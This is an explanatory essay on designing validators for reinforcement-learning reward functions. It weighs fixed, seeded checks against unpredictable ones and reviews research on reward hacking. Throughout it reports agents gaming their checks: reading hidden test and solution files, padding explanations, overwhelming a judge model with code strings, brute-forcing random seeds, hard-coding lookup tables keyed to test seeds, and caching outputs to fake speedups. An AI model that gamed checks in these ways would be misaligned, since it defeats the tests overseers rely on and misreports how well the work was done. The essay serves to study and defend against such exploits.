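# Repeatable or unpredictable: designing checks on the reward behaviour of learned agents

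## What a reward validator checks, and why it can be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a copy of a website, and after each action the environment gives it a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which may be written by hand, random or learned through training. A rollout is one complete run of a policy in an environment, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that rollout.

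*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an environment as four parts, (O, A, T, R): the observations an agent can receive, the actions it can take, a transition function T that gives the next observation, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each action in a given situation. Designers write R to get a task done, but training uses only the numbers R outputs, so any mismatch between those numbers and the task directly affects what the agent learns.

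In much current training of language models, R is a program, called the verifier, that checks whether the agent did the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one for an agent that operates a web browser. The verifier follows the run and checks whether the agent reached the right page, submitted the values that match the goal and arrived at the intended final state. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers into answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a key, execution-based checkers, which run the agent's output (a program against its tests, for example), and model-based verifiers, which use another language model to judge the output. All three kinds make mistakes, which are cases where the reward the verifier emits (r̃ in Gupta and Joshi's notation) differs from the reward the designer intends (r*).

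A validator is a separate check for such mistakes. It tests whether the reward that the verifier assigns behaves as its designers intend. The validator for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, takes actions known to solve a task, alters them in ways known to preserve or destroy the solution, and feeds both versions to the verifier. The Gaia2 developers call this procedure "verifying the verifier". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier, which means running it on many generated inputs, before any training starts.

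### A check of 300 rollouts

Suppose an agent's task in an environment is to fill in a web form with five fields. When the agent submits the form, the verifier gives a reward of 0.2 for each correct field, so the designers declare that every return lies between 0 and 1. A validator runs 10 policies, some scripted, some random and some trained, for 30 rollouts each, and fails the environment if any of the 300 returns falls outside the declared range. Comparing the returns from a finite number of rollouts with a declared limit is called a sampled bound check.

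Now suppose the verifier has a bug. On the rare occasions when the confirmation page loads slowly, an agent can submit the same form again, and the verifier rewards it again. Each reward still lies between 0 and 1, but the return reaches 2, so a limit on single rewards would miss the bug. Gym, an older library that gives environments a common interface, let designers declare such a limit as a minimum and maximum for each reward, with a default range from minus infinity to infinity.

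The checks that come with common tools are smaller than the 300-rollout example. One routine in Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker* takes ten random actions and looks for infinite or undefined numbers. The checker in Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, resets the environment with the seed 123 and takes one random action. It then resets with the same seed, repeats the action and requires the same reward, so a wrong reward will pass if it repeats.

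### Seeds, and three meanings of "reproducible"

The content of each form, the loading times and the choices of the random policies all vary by chance across the 300 rollouts. Software usually produces this randomness with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the validator fixes its seeds, the whole test repeats, with the same forms in the same order and the same delays.

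If the user doesn't set a seed, a new Gym environment picks one from a source such as the clock. For a long time, nobody could find out afterwards which seed it had picked. According to Gymnasium's *Release Notes*, version 1.0.0 of October 2024 began to store the seed, so a run can be repeated later even if the user didn't set one.

Programmers have good reasons to want repeatable results. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022) lists the unset seed as a code smell, a coding habit that tends to cause trouble, because results that can't be reproduced are hard to debug. The review *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) names unset seeds, and seeds that differ between libraries, as causes of flaky tests, which both pass and fail on unchanged code.

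"Reproducible" can mean at least three things here, and a validator may have one without the others.

The strictest check requires all 300 returns to be identical to the last digit. A seed is necessary for this but may not be enough. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) lists hardware, operating systems, compiler settings and the use of graphics processors among the things that can change a program's output. The environment can also change it. In Lunar Lander, a standard practice task, a reset did not fully clear the old simulated world, which caused non-determinism that Gymnasium's developers had to fix.

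A weaker requirement is that a rerun gives the same verdict, even if the digits differ slightly. Gymnasium's checker makes a similar distinction for observations stored as arrays. It treats a difference beyond a small tolerance (1e-5, relative and absolute) as a failure and only warns about a smaller one. A tolerance matters in the form example because a perfect form earns exactly 1, which is the limit. Rounding could put that sum slightly above 1 on one machine but not on another, and a validator with no tolerance would then pass the form on one machine and fail it on the other.

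The third meaning is the same conclusion from a new sample. Somebody draws 300 new rollouts, with other forms and other delays, and again finds no return outside the range. The US National Academies reserve a different word for this, as *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) explains: reproducibility involves the original data and code, replicability the collection of new data. Gundersen has a similar ladder, on which an experiment can reproduce the original outcome, only the analysis, or only the final interpretation. (The strict end of the ladder is already soft in practice. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) accepts an "adequately similar" outcome.)

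Gundersen also argues that repeating an experiment increases trust in its result but adds no evidence for the hypothesis, which requires a new and different experiment. For a validator, the result is "these 300 rollouts stayed in range" and the hypothesis is "returns in this environment stay in range". Rerunning the seeded check a thousand times supports only the first statement. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), which examines research on language processing, classes using a single fixed seed "for replicability" as risky. More than half of the 85 publications it examined contained that or another risky use. The paper concerns the seeds used in training neural networks, so it applies to validators only by analogy, but both cases involve mistaking a repeatable number for a general finding.

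### Accidental bugs and optimised exploits

So far this is ordinary software testing, which would mostly be enough if all reward bugs were accidents. In the Pusher task, for example, a simulated arm has to push a block, and Gymnasium's developers discovered that the block was lighter than air under newer versions of the physics engine. The bug was serious, but its location had nothing to do with how anyone would test for it. When a bug is accidental, the inputs to the check do not depend on the check, so a fair sample of rollouts runs into the bug about as often as later use does.

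*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, separates the uses of a verifier by where its inputs come from. When people use a verifier to sort recordings made without access to its scores, its errors average out over the collection. But if a policy trains on the scores, the inputs are no longer independent of them. Training then amounts to a search for inputs with high scores, including inputs whose high scores are wrong, and one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make the verifier unusable.

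Some figures that Gupta and Joshi collect show how much an attacker's success depends on search. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults for an agent to repair, an attacker with a single attempt found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks. An attacker that could try repeatedly succeeded on 28.5%, although the tests were equally faulty.

In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also report, the policy itself searched for exploits. The experimenters planted errors in the verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the share of problems the model solved at the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a planted error fired only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. The reward for the trigger, multiplied by how often the policy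 produced it at the start, predicted the damage. Counting a verifier's errors on a fixed set of outputs is therefore a poor way to predict how those errors will affect training.

Designers also cannot always list the dangerous inputs beforehand. In training runs with an early version of Gaia2's verifier, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These overwhelmed the language model that acted as judge, which then approved wrong work. A verifier's inputs also change as models improve, even if no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but 17% of those from a stronger one.

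The reward comes from the verifier, so training does not directly optimise agents to pass the validator. But if developers train several agents, discard those that fail the validator and continue from the rest, they are selecting for agents that pass. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive.

### How the 300-rollout check fails

If the double payment has a 1 in 300 chance of occurring in each rollout, independently of the others, the unseeded check misses it about 37% of the time. A team could see the check fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday without having changed anything. Worse, a team that had attempted a repair could not tell from the pass whether it had worked.

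Fixing the seeds solves that, but chance still matters when somebody picks them, and an unlucky choice hides the bug on every later run. A trained agent makes this worse. Over many rounds of selection, it can come to submit once on the 300 forms in the check and twice wherever else the site allows it. It can do this without recovering the seed, as long as it responds differently to those forms than to others. The validator then passes the environment on every run, even though the agent is exploiting the reward on other forms.

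*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a very similar case in a study of small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Charles Ofria wanted to stop these digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. He had given the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying when they appeared.

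Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but random inputs alone were not enough, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-giving tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could speed up afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing fast organisms as they ran.

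Whichever seeds are used, a return within its bounds may still reward the wrong behaviour. If the form's verifier checks that each field contains something, but not that the value is right, an agent that types nonsense into all five fields earns a return of 1 and passes the bound check. The 2018 collection includes an example. Researchers set GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, to work on a broken sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

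In the usual set-up that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier gives each response one reward, either 0 or 1. Such a verifier always passes a bound check with limits of 0 and 1, even if it rewards bad work or gives good work nothing. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents to follow rules, recommends replaying the untrained model's rollouts through the verifier to see whether it refuses actions the task requires. On the paper's own rule sets, the replay showed that the rules blocked some legitimate actions. These wrongful refusals accounted for 26 of the 71 training runs that had completed the task but counted as violations. A bound check takes little effort and catches some real bugs, including the reward that was given twice, but the rest of validation has to compare rewards with behaviour already known to be right or wrong. This raises the problem of seeds again, because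 the comparisons also need test cases that an agent may or may not have met.

Designers have taken three positions on the conflict between repeatability and unpredictability. Some fix the check and publish its seeds, so that anyone can rerun it and get the same verdict. Others make the check unpredictable by drawing new conditions after training has ended, and accept that the verdict may vary between draws. A third group chooses the conditions in advance, keeps them secret until the verdict, and then releases them so that others can repeat the check.

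## The case for fixed, repeatable checks

Suppose the 300-rollout check of the web form fails because rollout 214 has a return of 2. If the designers fixed the seeds, they can run rollout 214 again, pause after each action, and watch the page load slowly and the second submission earn a second reward. They can then change the verifier so that it gives only one reward per form, and rerun the rollout to see whether the return drops to 1. Without fixed seeds, they would have to wait for another slow page.

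Fixed seeds also help when the environment changes. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, in April 2026 the developers corrected the practice task Taxi, whose rain setting had not behaved as documented, and gave the task a new version number. A team that reruns its old check on the new version can attribute a changed verdict to the correction only if everything else in the check, including the seeds, stayed the same.

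Repeatable checks also help settle disputes. A company that sells an environment and a laboratory that trains agents in it may disagree about whether the environment passed. If the check is unseeded, both can run it honestly and get different verdicts. If the company publishes the code, policies and seeds, either before or after the verdict, an outsider can rerun the check and see who is right.

### What Gymnasium's checker tests

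The checker that comes with Gymnasium is a fixed check. Its developers recommend running it when first building an environment and again whenever the code changes.

Gymnasium's environment checker first confirms that the environment declares which actions it accepts and which observations it can return, and warns if a numeric range is infinite. It then tests the reset function, which starts a new episode and takes the seed. The checker resets with seed 123, resets again without a seed, and then does both again. The observations after the two seeded resets must match, and so must those after the two unseeded ones, because a random number generator that starts from the same point should also continue in the same way. Next it resets with seed 456 and fails the environment if the generator ends up in the same state as before, which catches environments that accept a seed and ignore it. It also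 warns if the environment has a default seed, because every run would then be identical unless the user asked otherwise, and Gymnasium environments are meant to repeat only on request.

The one-action test comes next and requires the same observation, reward, end-of-episode signal and extra information on both tries. According to a comment in the code, a single step should be enough for most environments. The checker skips this test if designers declare the environment non-deterministic. Another test compares the data from several calls and fails the environment if two observations share the same memory, because a later step could then overwrite the record of an earlier one. The last tests cover drawing the environment on screen and closing it.

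The file's only check on the reward is that it repeats in the one-action test. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.core* shows that version 0.29 of the library still had Gym's reward range attribute, but the checker never looks at it. In the form example, one action would not reach the confirmation page. A longer test would not help either, because the reward would be given twice in every run with the same seed. The checker establishes that seeds work, which a repeatable validator needs, but other tests have to check whether the reward is correct.

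### What repeatability costs with language models

Setting a seed is not enough to make runs repeatable when a language model is spread across many graphics processors. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, Hu, Huang and colleagues report that two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves in verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning. Computers round the result of each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give slightly different totals. Those totals feed into the choice of each word, and one changed word can alter the rest of the rollout.

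The developers of verl remove this variation at five layers, and a run repeats exactly only if all five are on:

1. In PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic, verl seeds every random generator, asks for deterministic versions of the calculations, and turns off a feature that times several routines and picks the fastest.
2. Before Python starts, verl fixes the seed of Python's hash function, which can otherwise change the order in which a program goes through its data. It passes this setting on to every worker process.
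3. vLLM, the engine that generates the text, handles requests in batches, and the output for one request can depend on what else is in the batch. verl switches on a mode that removes this dependence, and restarts the random generator from a known seed for each request.
4. Requests normally run in order of arrival, which depends on timing. verl gives every request its own priority and uses a fixed rule to choose the server.
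5. The reward model, a separate network that scores the outputs, supports neither batch independence nor priorities, so verl sends it one request at a time.

Hu and colleagues put the usual loss of throughput at 10–30% without a reward model, so the same work takes about 11–43% longer. The loss can be much larger with a reward model. They advise users to turn the feature on for debugging, research, and testing whether a code change has accidentally altered the results, and to leave it off in production training.

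Some gaps also remain however much computing time is used. Some operations on graphics processors have no deterministic version, and verl only warns about them. The feature doesn't cover agents that call outside tools between turns, such as one that fills in web forms, because the tools' response times vary between runs and change the order in which requests reach vLLM. Designers can still save such an agent's actions and replay them through the environment and the verifier. This is enough to debug a reward given twice, but it only tests behaviour that has already been recorded.

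### Comparing two versions on the same seeds

Repeatability can also save computing time. Suppose the designers want to know whether a change to an agent has raised its average return. Let A be the return of the old version in one rollout and B the return of the new one. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance term measures how much the two returns rise and fall together. If each version runs on its own seeds, the covariance is zero, because a slow page in one run doesn't affect the other. With a standard deviation of 10 for each version, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200. If both versions run on the same seeds, they face the same forms and delays, so their returns tend to move together. If the correlation is 0.9, the covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90, and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 2 × 90 = 20.

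The average difference over n pairs of rollouts has a variance of 200/n with separate seeds and 20/n with shared ones. For a standard error of 1, the designers therefore need 200 pairs with separate seeds but only 20 with shared ones. In general, when both versions have the same spread, sharing seeds multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 minus the correlation between paired results. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed, and a negative correlation would increase it.

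The noise in returns can be large enough to matter. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully ran trained policies for simulated robots 256 times each. For a four-legged robot with noise in its actions, half the returns of a typical policy trained with SAC, a common algorithm, lay more than 119 points from the median. For a typical policy trained with evolution strategies, the figure was 0.87. Enough rollouts for one policy may therefore be far too few for another.

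The saving depends on the two versions running under the same conditions, and a shared seed doesn't guarantee that. If the new version draws one extra random number early in the run, every later number shifts by one place, and the forms and delays no longer match. Designers can prevent this by giving each source of chance its own generator, such as one for the contents of the forms, one for the delays and one for the policy. For a language model that writes hundreds of words per rollout, a small change may make the two versions diverge even with separate generators, and the correlation could be far below 0.9.

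The statistical argument for paired seeds requires A and B to share seeds only within one comparison. The designers could draw new shared seeds for the next comparison and save just as many runs, so the argument gives no reason to keep the same seeds for years.

### Does a complete check need to be unpredictable?

The most ambitious argument for fixed checks is that predictability does no harm in itself. If Ofria's test had covered every input his digital organisms would ever meet, they could have passed only by copying themselves slowly everywhere. Similarly, if a check computes the intended reward correctly for any behaviour, an agent that studies the check can only learn to do what the designers want. On this view, hidden seeds make up for gaps in a check, and designers would do better to close the gaps.

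The designers of the web form could add a line of code that stops any rollout whose return goes above 1, rather than sampling 300 rollouts and hoping for a slow page. This line would run during training and use as well as testing, so an agent would gain nothing by recognising the test. Stable Baselines3 has a similar wrapper that checks every action, observation and reward for infinite and undefined numbers, and reports what caused the fault. But a limit on the return would still miss an agent that types nonsense into all five fields. To catch that agent, the designers need an exact way to recognise wrong behaviour. Two lines of work from 2026 attempt this. In one, researchers plant the wrong behaviour in advance, and in the other, they restrict the task until a program can work out every right answer.

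### Planting known exploits

Researchers usually find exploits by reading records of what an agent did, or by having another language model read them, and both methods miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, published in May 2026, deliberately plants exploits in the environment. It uses TextArena, a collection of text games, and wraps each game in a mock file system that the agent can explore. Each planted exploit has a function h(obs, a) that returns 1 if action a, taken after observation obs, triggers the exploit, and 0 otherwise.

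The games contain four kinds of exploit. In 13 games the wrapper hides a file with the solution. In 5 it exposes source code with a bug. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, the program pads any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In 8 two-player games the agent can find one file with its opponent's instructions and another whose text the opponent receives on every turn.

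Twelve language models played 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games each. Averaged over the four kinds of planted exploit, the models used an exploit in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They used the bugs most often (34.8%) and tampered with the opponent's text least often (3.8%). In further tests on a few of the games, most models used exploits more as the games got harder, and explicitly banning exploits lowered the rate, but not to zero.

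The models' wording was partly random, so a rerun would give somewhat different rates. But the detection is exactly repeatable because h returns the same verdict for the same sequence of actions no matter who runs it, unlike a human reader or a model acting as judge.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method in August to 89 programming and system-administration tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called admin, where the agent can reach them, and a monitor logs every access to the files. Five agents each attempted all 89 tasks under five different instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The monitor flagged 359 (16.4%) of the 2,183 runs that finished.

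The rates depended heavily on the instructions. With no warning, they ranged from 22.7% for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, the rates for four agents fell to between 11.8% and 25.0%, while Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the instruction named the folder and told the agents not to read it, three never did, GLM-5.2 did in 4.5% of runs, and Gemini did in 16.3%. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already executed the scripts in the folder, and in its reasoning it distinguished running a file from reading it.

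A flag proves that the agent opened the file, but not that it meant to cheat. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Roth and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete" because every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent can exploit a task in ways the monitor does not cover, so their rates are a lower bound.

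### Training against an exact verifier and seven faulty ones

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, come closer to a complete check by choosing a task small enough to calculate in full. The task concerns access rules, which allow or block requests such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the target domain and whether the message contains personal data. These features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out every decision.

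A language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. The exact verifier identifies the features that the explanation cites and tests whether they mattered. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features vary, and it is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The verifier measures precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set, and recall, the share of one such set that the explanation cites. It combines the two into a score, with penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision.

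The experimenters then built seven kinds of faulty verifier, each wrong in one respect, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every rollout in parallel but did not affect training. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 test cases from rule sets that it never trained on. The table gives the true score after training, with two figures where there were two runs. Selection error is the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.

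| Verifier used in training | What it does | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Scores precision and recall correctly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards citing enough features, ignores padding | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Omits precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Looks only at the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | 0.821 |
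| Random errors, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Has another model pick out the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier shows how a fixed but incomplete check fails. In the first run, its score on the test cases was 0.940, while the true score had dropped to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and received full marks because a long enough list is bound to be sufficient. The outcome-only verifier failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and so received the same reward. The training method learns from differences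 between rewards, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

The model trained against the exact verifier had just as much opportunity to adapt to it, and its explanations improved. This is the best evidence for the argument from completeness, although part of the result was built in because the same function was used for both training and evaluation. The improvement also carried over to new rule sets, which was not guaranteed.

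Some incomplete verifiers did no clear harm either. The one with outdated rules gave scores that were too low but mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking. This refines the earlier finding from Egashira's experiments that a verifier's overall error rate was a poor guide to the damage. Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error on a fixed set of artificial explanations, some faithful and some padded or wrong, without running any model. They predicted which kind of failure would follow from this measure, whether the verifier scored too high or too low on average, and how often its rewards all came out equal in a short trial. For the same amount of misranking that reached the training, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

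The size of the damage is much less certain. In the original runs, the sufficiency verifier lowered the model's true score by about 0.218. In ten runs on a second implementation, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of those it was within two standard errors of zero. The experimenters tested several explanations for the gap, and none accounted for it. Designers can use a repeatable audit of this kind to predict that a model will probably learn to pad, but not how much padding will lower its true score.

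### How far exact checks reach

Few tasks have only 124,416 possible inputs, so Arunkumar and colleagues also provide a second method, which works out the minimal sufficient sets by logic instead of listing every case. It agreed with the first method on all 124,416 requests. The researchers also translated 14 public access policies, written for real cloud and software systems, into a form that the exact verifier can handle. This meant simplifying them. For example, a streaming service's rule about when children may watch became a yes-or-no feature for bedtime. The verifier is exact about the simplified policy, but somebody has to check by hand that the simplification is faithful.

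The experimenters also used five of these real policies to test the model that had learned to pad. It still padded, and its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models they compared, above 0.728 for the model with no training. The differences between the combined scores could be due to chance. Even so, an exact calculation failed to expose a model that the same research had shown to be exploiting its reward, because the formula penalises long lists only lightly on these policies. The model's precision, 0.702, did hint at the problem. I think this is a more serious problem for the completeness argument than the small number of suitable tasks, because a verifier can compute a formula without error even when the formula poorly represents what the designers want.

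Another doubt about planted exploits is whether they resemble the ones that agents find for themselves. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of exploitation. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's specification, the models exploited 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, they exploited at most 2%. GLM-5.2 used exploits most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. How often an agent uses one kind of exploit is evidently a poor predictor of how often it will use another.

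Defenders of planted exploits can reasonably argue that a high exploit rate is informative. If an agent opens a forbidden solution file in 16% of its runs, the designers have learned something they need to know, whatever else the agent might do. A rate of zero is harder to interpret because the environments and recorded runs are public. A model that has trained on them could learn to stay out of folders called admin and still be just as inclined to exploit other mistakes.

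Designers can also add to a fixed check over time. Each new exploit becomes a permanent test case, as bugs do in ordinary software, and seeded fuzzing of the verifier can supply more cases. After each change, the designers rerun the whole collection to confirm that the old exploits have not come back. This protects against known exploits. The strings of code that overwhelmed Gaia2's judge were discovered only because an agent in training had started to use them.

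## The case for checks the agent cannot predict

If a fixed check always uses the same 300 forms, an agent can submit each of those once and submit other forms twice whenever a slow page allows it. It then gets the same result on the check as an honest agent and earns more reward. Even if the designers add each newly discovered exploit to the check, an agent can still treat the listed cases differently from the rest.

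Now suppose the designers freeze the agent, so that it learns nothing more, and only then generate 300 new forms and delays. An agent that has memorised the earlier check will have nothing to recognise. It will submit a form twice about as often in the check as it does elsewhere, so a large enough sample will catch it. Supporters of unpredictable checks conclude that memorising a check helps an agent pass only if the check stays the same.

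### The Brute and sticky actions

Researchers ran into this problem years ago with Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, and uses the game score as the reward. The console had no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and in almost all of them the same sequence of actions leads to the same result.

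In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested how well a program could do by exploiting deterministic games. Their program, the Brute, stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered. It replays the best sequence so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. Because the same actions always lead to the same result, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point to learn what it does. It cannot apply what it learned on one screen to a similar screen it reached another way.

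They compared the Brute on five games with DQN, a neural network that had made the ALE well known, and with Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that used hand-designed features. Each program played 50 million frames, and its score was the average over its last 100 episodes. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, where at each step, with probability 0.25, the environment repeated the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one.

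| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat both DQN and Sarsa(λ) in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to both in the other three games. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method in 45 of 55 games. Sticky actions cut the Brute's scores by at least 62% in every game, while DQN lost at most 11% and Sarsa(λ) at most 19%. The Brute had 50 million frames to adapt, because it trained with sticky actions from the start, in a version that estimated how likely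 each outcome was.

Memorised sequences fail when actions repeat at random. With a repeat probability of 0.25, each change of action takes effect on time with a probability of 0.75. A sequence that changes action 20 times therefore runs exactly as recorded with a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Replaying a recording also gives the agent no way to correct a late move, which it could do by looking at the screen.

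Where the randomness enters also matters. Other researchers had varied only the start of the game, by making the agent wait for a random number of steps or by starting from a random point in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect. A validator for the web form would leave a similar gap if it drew new contents for each form but kept the old loading times, because the slow pages would still come in the same places.

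Sticky actions became the standard, and the ALE's current environments use them by default, with the same probability of 0.25. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) counted only results with sticky actions when they compared their system, Go-Explore, with earlier ones, and noted that a rival's results came from easier, mostly deterministic conditions. During development, Go-Explore relies heavily on determinism, saving and restoring game states and recording the best action sequence to each place it reaches. It then trains a policy on those recordings with sticky actions switched on. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the recordings scored 24,758 and the final policy averaged 43,791. Designers can therefore develop an agent under repeatable conditions and still test it under unpredictable ones.

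Sticky actions only work if the repeats fall at different steps in each run. If every run uses the same seed, the repeats always come at the same steps, so the game is deterministic again and an agent can memorise a sequence of actions that works with those repeats.

### Agents that work out the randomness

The Brute needed millions of frames to find its sequences, but an agent that writes code can exploit the random generator directly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The agent had to write a policy for a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing which pays best. A good policy tries the options and gradually settles on the better ones. The payoffs came from a seeded generator, and the seed was a visible setting of the test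 program. One agent hard-coded the seed in its solution. Another searched about 200,000 candidate seeds until one reproduced the first round. With the seed, a solution could recover the hidden payoffs and choose the best option every time, which raised the score from about 0.4 for a genuine policy to a perfect 1.0. The code opened no private files and looked like a very good bandit policy.

The researchers built this case as a probe, so it shows that the exploit is possible but not how often agents use it. When Shao and colleagues audited 139 ordinary runs on a smaller version of MLS-Bench, they found no misleading scores. Across the audits in which they could trace every misleading score to a cause, a predictable generator accounted for 7 of the 352 misleading scores and publicly available answers for 303.

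Some of the ordinary cases do involve predictable tests. In CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight each other, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write one strong fighter. The test ran 100 rounds against the same opponent and let the fighter keep its memory between rounds. The model wrote a fighter that tried two standard strategies, recorded which one won, and used it for the remaining rounds. A test that changed opponents and cleared the memory between rounds would not have rewarded this.

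In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap, which they found while developing their benchmark for long tasks. Agents had to train a controller for a simulated two-legged walker, and the judge at first scored every submission on the same episode. One run reached a return of 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The developers then switched to scoring submissions on hidden sets of several seeds.

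The open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 recorded runs, all of which had passed their tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that one of these runs contained a patch that recognised when the random generator was using the test's seeds, and then returned answers from a table. The patch passed the tests, so the run became an example for the next model to imitate. The patch would have failed on a fresh seed, because the table held answers only for the test's seeds.

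New seeds do not remove every regularity. In another MLS-Bench probe, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A solution that assumed this order scored 0.639, up from 0.018, and would have worked with any seed, so the designers of such a test also have to shuffle the variables.

Inputs can also become predictable during a single test. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own benchmark of long programming tasks before releasing it. One task asks for a faster encryption function, and the verifier timed the function repeatedly on the same inputs. A submission that stored its outputs and returned them on later calls appeared to be 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call.

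### How hard a seed must be to guess

A hidden seed makes a check unpredictable only if the agent cannot guess it. *CostBench* (2025), which tests how well agents plan purchases of tool calls, uses a fixed seed to decide which tools become unavailable and how prices change. It argues that agents cannot memorise these events because they see them only during the run and carry no memory between tasks. That is reasonable for an agent that meets each task once, but it fails if the agent has trained on the tasks or can run the generator on candidate seeds and compare the results with what it sees.

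The defence against such a search is to have too many candidates. Assume that an agent can test a million seeds per second:

| Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2³², about 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

On average, the agent finds the seed halfway through the search. Many programs store seeds as 32-bit numbers, which gives the 2³² in the second row. That is over 20,000 times more than the MLS-Bench agent tried, but an agent with a few hours could still find the seed. With 128 bits, the search is infeasible even if the agent is a billion times faster.

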